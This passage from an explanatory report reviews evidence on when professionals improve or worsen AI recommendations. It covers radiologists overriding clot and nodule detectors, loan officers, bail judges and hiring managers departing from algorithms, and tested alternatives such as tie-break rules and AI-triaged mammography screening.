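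A fall in disagreement could mean that radiologists learned when to trust the AI. A radiologist who dismisses a flag and later hears that the patient had a clot has good reason to take the next flag more seriously. The fall could also reflect growing automation bias. After hundreds of alerts, she may glance at the orange warning and confirm the clot without examining the spot as critically as she once did.

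Suppose the AI flags 100 scans for clots, and radiologists who used to reject 30 of the flags now reject 12. If 15 of the 18 extra flags they now accept are real clots, 15 more patients get treatment they need and three get treatment they don't. If only three are real, 15 patients get needless treatment. The rejection rate falls from 30% to 12% in both cases, so it doesn't show which happened.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may encourage radiologists to agree with the AI to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. Some of the fall may also have come from sceptical radiologists leaving rather than changing their minds, since the average radiologist appears in the data for less than two years.

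For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after she had opened the case, so she had at least a chance to start forming her own view. This makes blind acceptance a little less likely, though she could still change her view to match the AI's before signing.

Death rates stayed roughly the same after the AI was introduced. This is reassuring about the system as a whole but is weak evidence about overrides, because radiologists dismissed a flag in only 1.7% of scans. Even if half of those flags marked real clots, and missing each one raised the patient's risk of death by 20 percentage points, the overall death rate would rise by less than 0.2 points. About 5% of patients died within 30 days, so other changes could easily hide an increase of that size.

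### Some radiologists still rejected half

Rejection rates varied widely between radiologists. In the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected almost none of the AI's flags, while one at the 95th percentile rejected about half. Women rejected 12% of flags and men 18%, but experience made no clear difference. If these radiologists saw similar patients, some were probably rejecting too many flags or too few.

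Some of the variation in how often radiologists rejected the AI's flags is probably due to chance. The AI flagged about 6,700 scans, and 187 radiologists signed reports after its introduction, an average of 36 flags each over several years. A radiologist who saw four flags in a year and rejected two would have a 50% rejection rate.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's image of the suspicious spot. Radiologists who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with the AI most, in 91% of flagged scans. Those who did so for 8% or 45% of alerts agreed in 81%. The researchers suggest that the 8% group bypassed the AI, while the 45% group checked its evidence closely and found reasons to reject it. If so, radiologists who ignore the AI and radiologists who examine it carefully could have the same override rate, and we would expect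 the careful ones to have a higher *q*. The study has no verdicts to test this.

### Why follow-up scans can't settle it

Second scans give limited evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI was right about the first, because few followed a disagreement. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan went through the AI, 1,375 (3.8%) had another within 30 days. Among these, the published percentages correspond to 48 patients in whom only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan and 26 in whom only the AI had.

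| First scan | Second scan: both found a clot | Second scan: both found none | Second scan: only the radiologist found one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 15% | 54% | 31% |
| Only the AI found a clot | 31% | 65% | Not reported |

The 54% is weak evidence that radiologists often diagnosed clots that weren't there, because treatment can clear a real clot before the second scan. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36% of repeat scans.

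By contrast, the 31% in the second row could overstate how often radiologists were wrong to dismiss the flag. These patients may have had a clot all along, or they may have developed one after a correctly cleared scan. The 31% is also only eight of 26 patients.

Doctors are also more likely to order a second scan if the patient is getting worse or the first result was doubtful, so the 3.8% may differ from other patients. Finally, the same kind of reader and the same AI assessed the second scan, so an unusual blood vessel that caused the AI to make an error the first time could do so again.

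An expert review of the original disagreements, like Northwell's, would be more informative. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the fact that scans go to radiologists almost at random. If patients whose radiologist often rejects the AI's flags do worse than similar patients whose radiologist rejects fewer, the rejections are probably doing harm.

### When radiologists and AI read separately

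A Dutch academic hospital got almost the opposite result from Northwell's with a tool from the same company. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared Aidoc's AI with radiologists who had read 3,316 scans without it. Of 717 patients with clots, the AI missed 23 and the radiologists missed 60. The AI also raised fewer false alarms, with two compared to the radiologists' nine.

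The difference is partly because Northwell's radiologists saw the AI's output. A radiologist who sees a flag and recognises a clot she had missed will agree with the AI. This removes a disagreement in which the AI would have been right and raises *q* among those that remain. This can't explain why the tool missed about 3% of clots at the Dutch hospital and 15% at Northwell. The patients, scanners, software versions or methods of checking may have differed.

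Tudi, Abudoubari and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, tested all three arrangements on the same patients. They used 600 scans from three hospitals in Xinjiang, China, and software from United Imaging, which employs one of the researchers. Radiologists first read each scan alone and then reviewed it with the AI's output. The paper states how many errors each arrangement made, but the accuracy rates it gives for each hospital imply much larger numbers:

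| Who read the scans | Errors stated in the text | Errors implied by the accuracy rates |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 43 (7 missed clots, 36 false alarms) | 115 (52 missed, 63 false alarms) |
| Radiologists alone | 29 (17 missed, 12 false alarms) | 61 (30 missed, 31 false alarms) |
| Radiologists with AI | 7 (2 missed, 5 false alarms) | 43 (12 missed, 31 false alarms) |

In both sets of figures, radiologists with AI made fewer errors than either radiologists or AI alone, a result known as synergy. They were more accurate than AI alone by 6 percentage points in the first set and 12 in the second. But the AI missed fewer clots than the radiologists in one set and more in the other, so the study doesn't reliably show which kind of error each tended to make.

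Part of the improvement may also have come from reading the scans twice, since no group reread them without AI. Tudi and colleagues excluded scans on which the senior radiologists couldn't confidently agree, which are the cases where overriding the AI would be hardest. In their study, 45% of patients had clots, compared with about 10% in the American records, so the error rates may not apply to an ordinary emergency department.

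An AI can help a radiologist even if it is much worse than she is. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* examined lung clots in patients scanned for other reasons, such as cancer. After one hospital introduced an AI to detect these clots, the share of scans with a reported clot rose from 0.35% to 0.63%, although the AI caught only about 66% of the clots in the scans it analysed. A radiologist who is checking whether a tumour has grown may not be looking for a clot, so even an unreliable reminder can be useful. However, the study compared two periods a year apart, so other changes may have contributed to the rise.

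### Lung nodules

Radiologists disagreed with AI far more often about lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancers. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) examined 650 scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. The AI's output conflicted with the radiologist's report in 546 of them (84%). In 52% of all scans, the conflict was about a nodule that could affect the patient's care. A chest radiologist reviewed the conflicts and upheld the original report in all but two of the 546 scans.

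A conflict here differs from a disagreement about a clot because the AI had to match the report on the number, location and size of the nodules. A scan could therefore count as a conflict even if the AI and the radiologist had both found the same dangerous nodule. The 52% may also be too high. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues generally defined important nodules as at least 6 mm, but two of their examples of missed important nodules were 4 mm and 2 mm.

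The near-perfect record of the original reports is also less impressive than it looks, because the reviewer was one of the paper's three authors and could see both the AI's output and the original report. Measuring a small nodule involves judgment, so a reviewer who starts from a colleague's measurement may see little reason to change it. The study gives good evidence that this AI's output was not fit to go into a report unchecked, but much weaker evidence that the radiologists were almost always right.

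### Why the language-model trials came out differently

Doctors who consulted language models usually did worse than the model alone, whereas the radiologists at Northwell clearly improved on their AI. One reason is that the clot detectors are narrower and mostly older than the language models. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* describes Aidoc's tool as an image-recognition network that highlights suspicious scans in the radiologist's list. Its main use is *triage*, moving urgent cases to the front of the queue. A tool can do this very well even if it misses small clots, because a radiologist will read every scan anyway.

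According to AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?*, a trial led by Steven Rothenberg at the University of Alabama at Birmingham found that AI triage shortened patients' waits but did not make radiologists more accurate or reduce the number of lung clots they missed.

A clot detector also can't replace the radiologist's whole reading, even if it is better at finding clots. The same scan may show pneumonia, a tumour or a strained heart, which the detector would not report. *AI alone* is therefore more limited here than in the language-model trials, where the model tried to answer the whole question. The 1.7-point gain at Northwell covers only whether there was a clot.

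The radiologists at the Dutch hospital were also very accurate without AI. They were right about clots in 98% of scans, though most scans had no clot. In the language-model trials, the AI was usually better at the task than the people using it. The pooled experiments found that people tend to make an AI's results worse when it is better than they are.

Hospital radiologists also have more private information than doctors working from a written case. They can look at the patient's earlier scans, read why the doctor ordered this one and phone the ward, whereas the clot detector analyses only the images. Such information helped the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment, and some of the successful overrides at Northwell may have relied on it too. The published results don't give the reasons for the overrides, so we can't tell how many did.

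The last difference is that radiologists decided what counted as correct. In the Northwell, Xinjiang and lung-nodule studies, another radiologist settled disputed scans by looking at much the same images, and may have shared the first radiologist's habits. If both tended to dismiss faint shadows and the AI correctly flagged one as a clot, the study would record an AI error. Small clots are especially difficult because experts often disagree about them.

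This problem probably doesn't account for the whole benefit at Northwell. The specialists sided with the radiologists in about 630 of roughly 710 disagreements. For the radiologists' final say to have added nothing, the specialists' mistakes in the radiologists' favour would have to outnumber their mistakes in the AI's favour by about 270. Far fewer mistakes would change the result for the AI flags that radiologists dismissed. If a missed clot is four times as bad as a needless treatment, about ten wrong verdicts in the radiologists' favour would make the dismissals harmful overall.

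The Northwell scans date from 2021 to 2023, and newer tools could also change the result. Aidoc is now testing a system that interprets the images and drafts the whole report, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). A hospital that adopted such a system would need to measure again how often its radiologists were right to overrule it.

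## Overrides in lending, investment, courts and hiring

When a radiologist overrules an AI, another expert can recheck the scan, but overrides by lenders, judges and recruiters often can't be checked because outcomes exist only for granted loans, released defendants and hired applicants. This selective labels problem, mentioned earlier in connection with bail, can make overrides look better or worse than they are.

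### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants before trial. A judge releases 90 of them, but overrides the algorithm and detains the other 10. Of the 90, 12 reoffend. Nobody can observe how many of the 10 would have reoffended if released.

| | If 8 of the 10 would have reoffended | If none of the 10 would have reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders with the judge's overrides | 12 | 12 |
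| Reoffenders if the algorithm had decided | 20 | 12 |
| Effect of the overrides | Stopped 8 people from reoffending, detained 2 needlessly | Detained 10 people needlessly |

The court's records would be identical whether eight of the detained defendants would have reoffended or none. A researcher might assume that the detained defendants were like the released ones, of whom 13% reoffended, and conclude that the overrides stopped about one person from reoffending. That estimate would make the overrides look much worse than they were if the true number was eight, and slightly better if it was none.

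Random assignment helps researchers estimate how many detained defendants would have reoffended if released. Suppose the court allocates cases at random, and a more lenient judge releases all 100 defendants in a similar group. If 20 of them reoffend, then about 20 of the first judge's defendants would probably have reoffended if she had released everyone. Only 12 of those she released did, so about eight of the 10 she detained would probably have reoffended. Chance could easily produce such a difference between two judges, but it matters less with thousands of cases. If no judge releases everyone, researchers can plot reoffending against release rates and extend the line to 100%.

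Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, show how much random assignment helps in estimating the share of bail judges who did worse than an algorithm. Without it, they could say only that the share was between 0% and 98%.

### Suppliers who adjust a credit limit

Businesses often let other businesses pay for goods later, which makes the supplier a lender. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 of these lenders in the United States. All used a platform that predicts whether a customer will pay on time and recommends a credit limit. Its model, a neural network introduced in 2017, is old by current standards.

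At the end of November 2018, the platform gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider to move the recommended limit up or down. It instructed them to use the slider to add their expertise and private information. These lenders then departed further from the recommendations than the others did. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and moved some credit from the safest-rated customers to lower-rated ones, without lending more in total.

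Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more for lenders with the slider than for those without it. The benefit came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private ones that used social media, the extra discretion made no clear difference, perhaps because the model already had most of the relevant information. Comments in the platform's records show what a supplier might know about an obscure customer, such as one customer's promise to pay eventually because the supplier had been generous with its terms from the start.

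However, payments worsened among customers that several suppliers were competing for. Lenders with the slider also received more orders, so they may have knowingly accepted slower payment to win sales. The model predicted only whether a customer would pay on time, while the supplier also wanted to sell goods. An override that looks like a mistake in the credit data can therefore still make money for the supplier.

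The experiment compares more discretion with less, rather than people with AI alone. Many lenders without the slider could already depart somewhat from the recommendation. Two months is too short to see most serious losses, and the main measure of default included payments up to 30 days late. Costello and colleagues did not register their subgroups in advance, so the finding about social media is less certain than the overall result. The selective labels problem is milder here than in most lending because the suppliers mainly changed how much credit a customer got.

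### A lender that brought its loan officers back

At one small-business lender in China, loan officers made the decisions until 2020, an AI made them by itself from 2021 to mid-2023, and since then officers have had the final say over the AI's recommendations. The lender brought people back after regulators capped interest rates. It could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk, so the AI refused too many applications for the business to grow.

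*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies loans that loan officers approved in 2024. A fairly modern AI that uses more than 20,000 variables recommends whether to approve each loan, as well as its amount, interest rate and length. An officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and decides.

The officers' changes increased profit in 52% of cases but reduced it on average by about 0.5% of the amount lent. This is possible because a default may cost the lender most of the loan, while a repaid loan earns only some interest.

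Officers did better when their written comments contained information that is hard to put into a database, such as details of the applicant's suppliers and customers, whether family members would help with repayment, and the background to a lawsuit. This information was especially valuable for loans that the AI had recommended refusing, which made up 61% of the loans that officers approved.

Officers did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower or to the colleague who brought in the application. They also did worse when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and at the end of the day on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet weekly targets. Their performance also fell on complex applications, during busy periods and in the half hour before dinner. In the researchers' model, complexity and fatigue together explained more of the variation in the officers'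 results than either the useful information or the conflicts of interest.

In July 2024, the lender began explicitly judging officers on how many of their loans defaulted, as well as on how many they approved. After that, hard-to-record information added more value, and most conflicts of interest did less damage. But complexity and fatigue did more damage, perhaps because the officers now had more to think about. Better incentives may not be enough if officers are overloaded.

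The study's main weakness is that it covers only approved loans. If officers refused some applicants whom the AI would have accepted, those decisions could have saved or cost the lender a lot. Chen and colleagues also had to calculate what the AI's recommendations would have earned. Where the AI recommended refusing a loan, that depends on how the lender would have used the money instead. The useful information was not assigned at random either, and officers may have written more about applicants who were already good prospects.

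ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. The experiment compared two ways of using the same advice, so the officers could have improved and still done worse than the AI alone.

### Machines and people approving car loans

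*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) compares human and automated lending decisions more directly. A large American car lender introduced an automated system in 2013 and randomly assigned each application either to the system or to an underwriter, the employee who decides whether to lend and on what terms. About two million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

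The machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the underwriters', and borrowers defaulted on them 6.8% less often. Interest rates on the machine's loans were also about 0.4 percentage points higher. The profit difference was about the same when the researchers looked only at completed loans.

Some of the underwriters' losses came from trying to win business. The lender restricted high-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters competed with other lenders for each loan and could make a more attractive offer if the loan was just under that limit. They approved unusually risky borrowers there and charged them too little. Within three years, the default rate on loans just below the limit was 8 percentage points lower for the machine's loans than for the underwriters'.

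In the published version, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) report that underwriters and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters did much worse on riskier and more complex loans, while the machine's results stayed fairly stable. At least in this market, a lender that automated the easy loans and kept people for the hard ones would therefore be giving people the loans on which they did worst compared with the machine.

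Random assignment gave the underwriters and the machine similar applicants, but the researchers could measure profit only on loans that were made. Profit per loan does not show which side would have made more money in total if one approved more loans or lost more customers by charging higher rates. The experiment also does not measure overrides, because the machine replaced the underwriters, who did not see its decision or have the final say.

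### Share prices and investment advice

Forecasts of share prices avoid the selective labels problem because everyone can see the later price whatever the analyst predicted. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an AI that forecasts prices using company disclosures and economic data, but not analysts' own forecasts. According to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), its forecasts were more accurate than 54.5% of the target prices analysts issued between 2001 and 2018.

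The AI's advantage was fairly narrow and did not hold everywhere. Cao and colleagues found that analysts did better when a forecast required knowledge of how a business works, as with companies in financial distress or those whose value lies in intangible assets such as patents. The AI did better when information was plentiful and easy to interpret. Combining analysts and the AI improved on the AI's forecasts and greatly reduced extreme errors.

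But the combination was a model that used analysts' forecasts as one of its inputs. The analysts helped without having the final say, so this is not evidence that they should be able to overrule the AI. The researchers also built the AI afterwards and tested it on past data. The analysts may have had aims other than accuracy, such as staying on good terms with the companies they covered.

Having a person make the final decision can also affect whether customers follow good advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a study at a large European savings bank that compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice from an AI and a human banker who had the final say. Advice involving the banker was no worse, and customers were more likely to follow it, which left them better off. Comparing only the quality of the advice would miss this benefit. The benefit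 depends on the advice being good, however, because a banker could also make customers more likely to follow bad advice.

### Judges who depart from a risk score

The bail study by Angelova and colleagues provides some of the strongest evidence on overrides outside medicine. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss a court date or face a new arrest before trial. It added up points for factors such as age and previous arrests, so it was much simpler than modern AI. Judges saw the algorithm's recommendation but could override it for any reason.

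Judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

To compare a judge fairly with the algorithm, the researchers had to separate skill from strictness. A judge who detains nearly everyone will have few people reoffending, however badly she predicts who is dangerous. So they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores:

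effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate among those the algorithm would have released

Misconduct here means a missed court date or a new arrest. Since cases went to judges almost at random within each shift, the researchers could estimate how much misconduct there would have been among the people a particular judge detained if they had been released.

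An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random, although that figure has a wide margin of error.

#### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so *d* was similar in both groups, but *q* differed. Experience, sex, race and political party did not clearly distinguish the groups. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

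The two groups used the information in the risk score in almost the same way, so the difference probably came from how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. They were also more likely to require supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems, and less likely to set money bail.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to details that predicted little, such as an address in another state, and too little to warning signs that pretrial officers had noted. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After a defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate did not clearly change.

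These comparisons are less certain than the main result. The researchers could not reliably identify which individual judges were in the best 10%, so they divided judges into those with at least a 10% chance of beating the algorithm and those with a lower chance, then compared the two groups. Some judges in the "better" group were therefore probably worse than the algorithm.

#### Liberty and fairness

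Comparing judges at the same release rate doesn't show how many people a court should detain, because that depends on how much one person's freedom is worth compared with another's safety. But the results suggest that this court could have detained fewer people with little additional misconduct. The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, and the researchers estimated that it would have been 14.7% if the court had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those detained would have committed misconduct if released. The margin of error is large enough that the detained defendants could have been riskier than the others, but judges were clearly not very good at identifying the dangerous ones.

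The less accurate judges were also not giving up accuracy to treat people more equally. Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm, and those judges tended to be the more accurate ones. The less accurate judges were not concentrating on the worst crimes either, because 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society.

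If police are quicker to arrest people from some neighbourhoods, a judge who allows for that may look inaccurate on any measure based on arrests, even when her view of the defendant is right. The study's estimates also depend on extending a trend to judges who release everyone, though several other methods gave similar results.

These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing lasted less than five minutes and the prosecutor was almost never there, so the judges had little chance to discover anything decisive. A judge who questioned the defendant and heard from both lawyers might do better.

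Public pressure changed how judges used the algorithm without making them more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct rates barely changed. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a recommendation to be lenient raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that following a recommendation carries less personal risk for judges, because they can point to it if something goes wrong.

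### Managers who overrule a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service work similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. Applicants took an online test, and an early algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 25% longer. This mattered because the firms paid to train new employees, and half of those who left did so within about three months.

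The researchers then studied 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after the test's introduction. They counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. They divided the number of exceptions by the largest number the manager could have made, to allow for differences between groups of applicants.

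A short model explains what the exceptions could reveal. Let *a* be an applicant's value to the firm, *b* the applicant's appeal to the manager for other reasons, and *k* the weight the manager gives to that appeal. The manager chooses the applicants with the highest expected value of

(1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*

If *k* is zero, a manager makes an exception only when an interview or a CV reveals something good that the test missed, so managers who make more exceptions should hire better people. If *k* is large, more exceptions should mean worse hires. The appeal *b* could come from a shared hobby or from a confident misreading of the interview, so the model does not separate favouritism from overconfidence.

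Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, with stays about 6% shorter when a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above average. Where the researchers could measure output per hour, they found no sign that these employees made up for their shorter stays by working faster.

The biggest weakness in this result is that the firms did not record job offers. If every green applicant turned down the job, a manager who then hired a yellow one would appear to have overruled the test. The result held in cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error was less likely. Managers were also not randomly assigned to applicants, so some may have had weaker green applicants than others.

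Hoffman and colleagues could observe some of the missing outcomes because some better-rated applicants whom a manager had passed over were hired at the same place in a later month. Passed-over green applicants stayed 14% longer than the red ones hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellow ones stayed 12% longer. The difference between passed-over green applicants and yellow ones was only 4% and could be due to chance. People who still wanted the job months later may have been unusually keen, although those who waited longer were not generally better employees.

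The managers in this study rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. The jobs also involved a single, simple task. A manager choosing a surgeon or a research director might learn much more from an interview, and the researchers warn against applying their result to more skilled work.

### When a hard case is a reason to override

The findings on difficult cases seem to conflict. Suppliers improved on their model most for obscure companies, and stock analysts did well with companies in distress. But the car lender's underwriters did worst on complex loans, and the Chinese loan officers struggled with complicated applications.

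One explanation is that cases can be hard for two reasons. Sometimes the algorithm lacks an important fact that a supplier who deals with the customer every week may have. In other cases, the facts are available but hard to combine, as when a car buyer has a low credit score, heavy debts and an irregular income. An underwriter who gets the application through a dealership probably has little information that the algorithm lacks, and is worse at combining the facts. If this is right, professionals should override an algorithm only when they can name something relevant that it left out, not just because a case is hard.

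Extra information does not always lead to better decisions. The bail judges all received similar reports containing facts that the score ignored, and most of them used those facts badly. The Chinese officers had half an hour with each applicant, but they were less useful when they were tired or had a target to meet.

Organisations also can't identify who uses discretion well by counting overrides. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm equally often, although hiring managers who made frequent exceptions tended to get worse results. Measuring *q* for each person takes a lot of data. The judges averaged about 600 cases each, and the estimates were still generally too noisy to rate individuals reliably. The estimates were still informative, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

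Better algorithms will probably make it harder for people to improve on their decisions. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the points system with a more sophisticated model that used the same facts, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%. A newer system could also use facts about defendants' mental health or finances that only the judges had considered. The better judges would then lose some of their advantage, although somebody would still have to collect and check those facts.

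## Tested alternatives to giving the professional the last word

In most of the studies so far, a professional saw the AI's recommendation and then decided. Researchers and hospitals have also tried arrangements that limit or remove the professional's final say. An arrangement that reduces errors could still fall short on accountability, attention to patients and clients as individuals, or professional standing, which are the other reasons for human control.

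### Independent judgments and a tie-breaker

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person judges the case and settles it.

The researchers compared this tie-break rule with ordinary AI advice on 10 existing datasets, which contained more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, detecting fake videos and predicting rearrest. The rule was more accurate on all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

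The rule did better because people were reluctant to change their minds. When the AI correctly contradicted a person's first answer, the person adopted its advice only 34% of the time, while a tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. Tie-breakers were worse at stopping the AI's errors, rejecting its wrong answers in 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who received the advice directly. But the AI was right in most disagreements, so the rule still did better overall.

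These averages also show roughly how each arrangement compares with AI alone:

| Per 100 cases | Person decides after seeing the advice | Second person breaks ties |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that went against the AI | 24 | 12 |
| Share of those that were correct (*q*) | 43% | 50% |
| Change from AI alone | 3 or 4 fewer correct | About the same |

The tie-break rule halved the number of overrides and made them more reliable, but on average it only brought accuracy back to about the level of the AI alone. On tasks where people with advice already did better than the AI, the tie-break rule did better still.

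Under this rule, it takes two people to overrule the AI. Let *h* be a person's accuracy and *a* the AI's. If everybody's errors are unrelated:

change from AI alone = (1 − *a*)*h*² − *a*(1 − *h*)²

A majority vote among an AI and two people can be more accurate than the AI alone, even if both people are less accurate than the AI. If the AI is right 90% of the time, each person is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the vote raises accuracy by 2.8 points. If each person is right only 70% of the time, the vote lowers accuracy by 3.2 points. In practice, errors are related because a confusing scan can mislead everyone, so the benefit will usually be smaller.

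An AI whose errors differ from people's can therefore be a better choice than the most accurate one available. Alex Moehring, who worked on the radiologist experiment described earlier, similarly says in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that advice from a slightly weaker AI can help more if the AI learned from information the person doesn't already have.

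Berger's study tested the tie-break rule by combining decisions that people had already made separately. Nobody worked under the rule, and a doctor who knew she was settling a dispute might decide differently. The rule also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. A hospital could save senior doctors' time by having junior doctors read first and senior doctors settle the ties. The least accurate third of participants gained 17 points over ordinary AI advice when the tie-breaker came from the most accurate third. But a second opinion is little use if nobody is good at the task. The rule did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons, all on spotting fake hotel reviews, which people working alone got right only 51% of the time.

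*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a more cautious version, which a breast-screening centre used on real patients. Two people read each mammogram and a third settled any disagreement, all without seeing the AI's result. If they decided not to recall the woman for more tests but the AI had flagged her mammogram, two or three senior readers reviewed it with the AI's marks on the image. In this arrangement, called an additional read in the study, the AI can trigger a second look but can't cancel a recall. This makes sense if missing a cancer is much worse than recalling a healthy woman.

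### Votes weighted by confidence

A tie-break rule counts every vote equally, even that of a doctor who is nearly guessing. Other researchers have weighted some opinions more than others. In 2025, Nikolas Zöller and colleagues combined diagnoses from physicians and five language models on more than 2,000 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models, because physicians and models tended to make different errors.

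The simplest weighted vote multiplies odds. Suppose a mole is equally likely to be cancerous or harmless before anyone gives an opinion. One doctor is 60% sure that it is cancer and another is 70% sure, while an AI is 90% sure that it is harmless. The doctors' odds are 3 to 2 and 7 to 3, which multiply to 3.5 to 1 in favour of cancer. The AI's odds are 9 to 1 against. The AI wins although two doctors voted against it, and the combined chance of cancer is

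3.5 / (3.5 + 9) = 28%

If the second doctor had been 90% sure, the doctors' combined odds would have been 13.5 to 1, and the chance of cancer would have been 60%.

A patient with a 28% chance of cancer should probably have a biopsy even if "harmless" won the vote. If a missed cancer is four times as bad as a needless biopsy, a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the chance of cancer is above 20%. A hospital should therefore use the probability the vote produces, not just the winning answer.

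The calculation assumes that the voters' errors are unrelated and that people who say they are 90% sure are right 90% of the time. An overconfident doctor would have too much influence. Weighting doctors by their past accuracy would solve this, but doing so requires many cases with known outcomes.

Voting leaves professionals with less authority than they usually want. A doctor could make the right diagnosis, lose the vote and have to explain the wrong one to her patient. It would be hard to blame her, so the hospital that chose the rule should answer for the result. Voting also threatens individual attention to patients, because the others can outvote the only voter who knows the decisive fact about a patient. The voters should therefore share the facts of the case before voting, but not their opinions. Doctors would at least keep forming their own judgments, which should help preserve their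 skills.

### Dividing the cases

The pooled experiments suggested that people and AI do better when they handle different parts of a task. People and AI could also divide the cases, with the AI deciding those where it is reliable and people deciding the rest.

Suppose an AI is confident about 600 of 1,000 scans. A radiologist overrides it on 20 of these and is right about six, so she introduces eight more errors than she corrects. On the other 400 scans, she overrides it 60 times and is right about 40, a net gain of 20 correct answers. Overall, her final say adds 12 correct answers. If the AI decided the 600 scans alone, she would add 20 correct answers and read 600 fewer scans.

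In a 2025 editorial, summarised in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), the Harvard AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol proposed that hospitals separate the roles of AI and radiologists. They argued that radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. The AI could prepare the background to a case before the radiologist interprets the images, or the radiologist could interpret them first and leave the report to the AI. A hospital could also let the AI manage some cases entirely, for example by clearing normal scans and passing on the abnormal ones. Rajpurkar and Topol did not test these arrangements in the editorial, but called for pilot programmes to measure their effects.

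#### What the mammography trials tested

The largest trial of dividing cases is MASAI, a Swedish study of mammography screening. In Sweden, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. In the trial, an AI scored each scan for risk, sent it to one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to this arrangement or to the usual two readers.

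| Result | With AI | Usual two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after a screening that didn't find it. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the AI arrangement was not substantially worse. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the arrangement also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers at screening. Many Swedish regions have begun using AI this way.

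Detecting the extra cancers may not have helped every patient. The published figures imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI than without (338 versus 262), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening would probably have found some of the additional cancers, and a few might never have caused harm.

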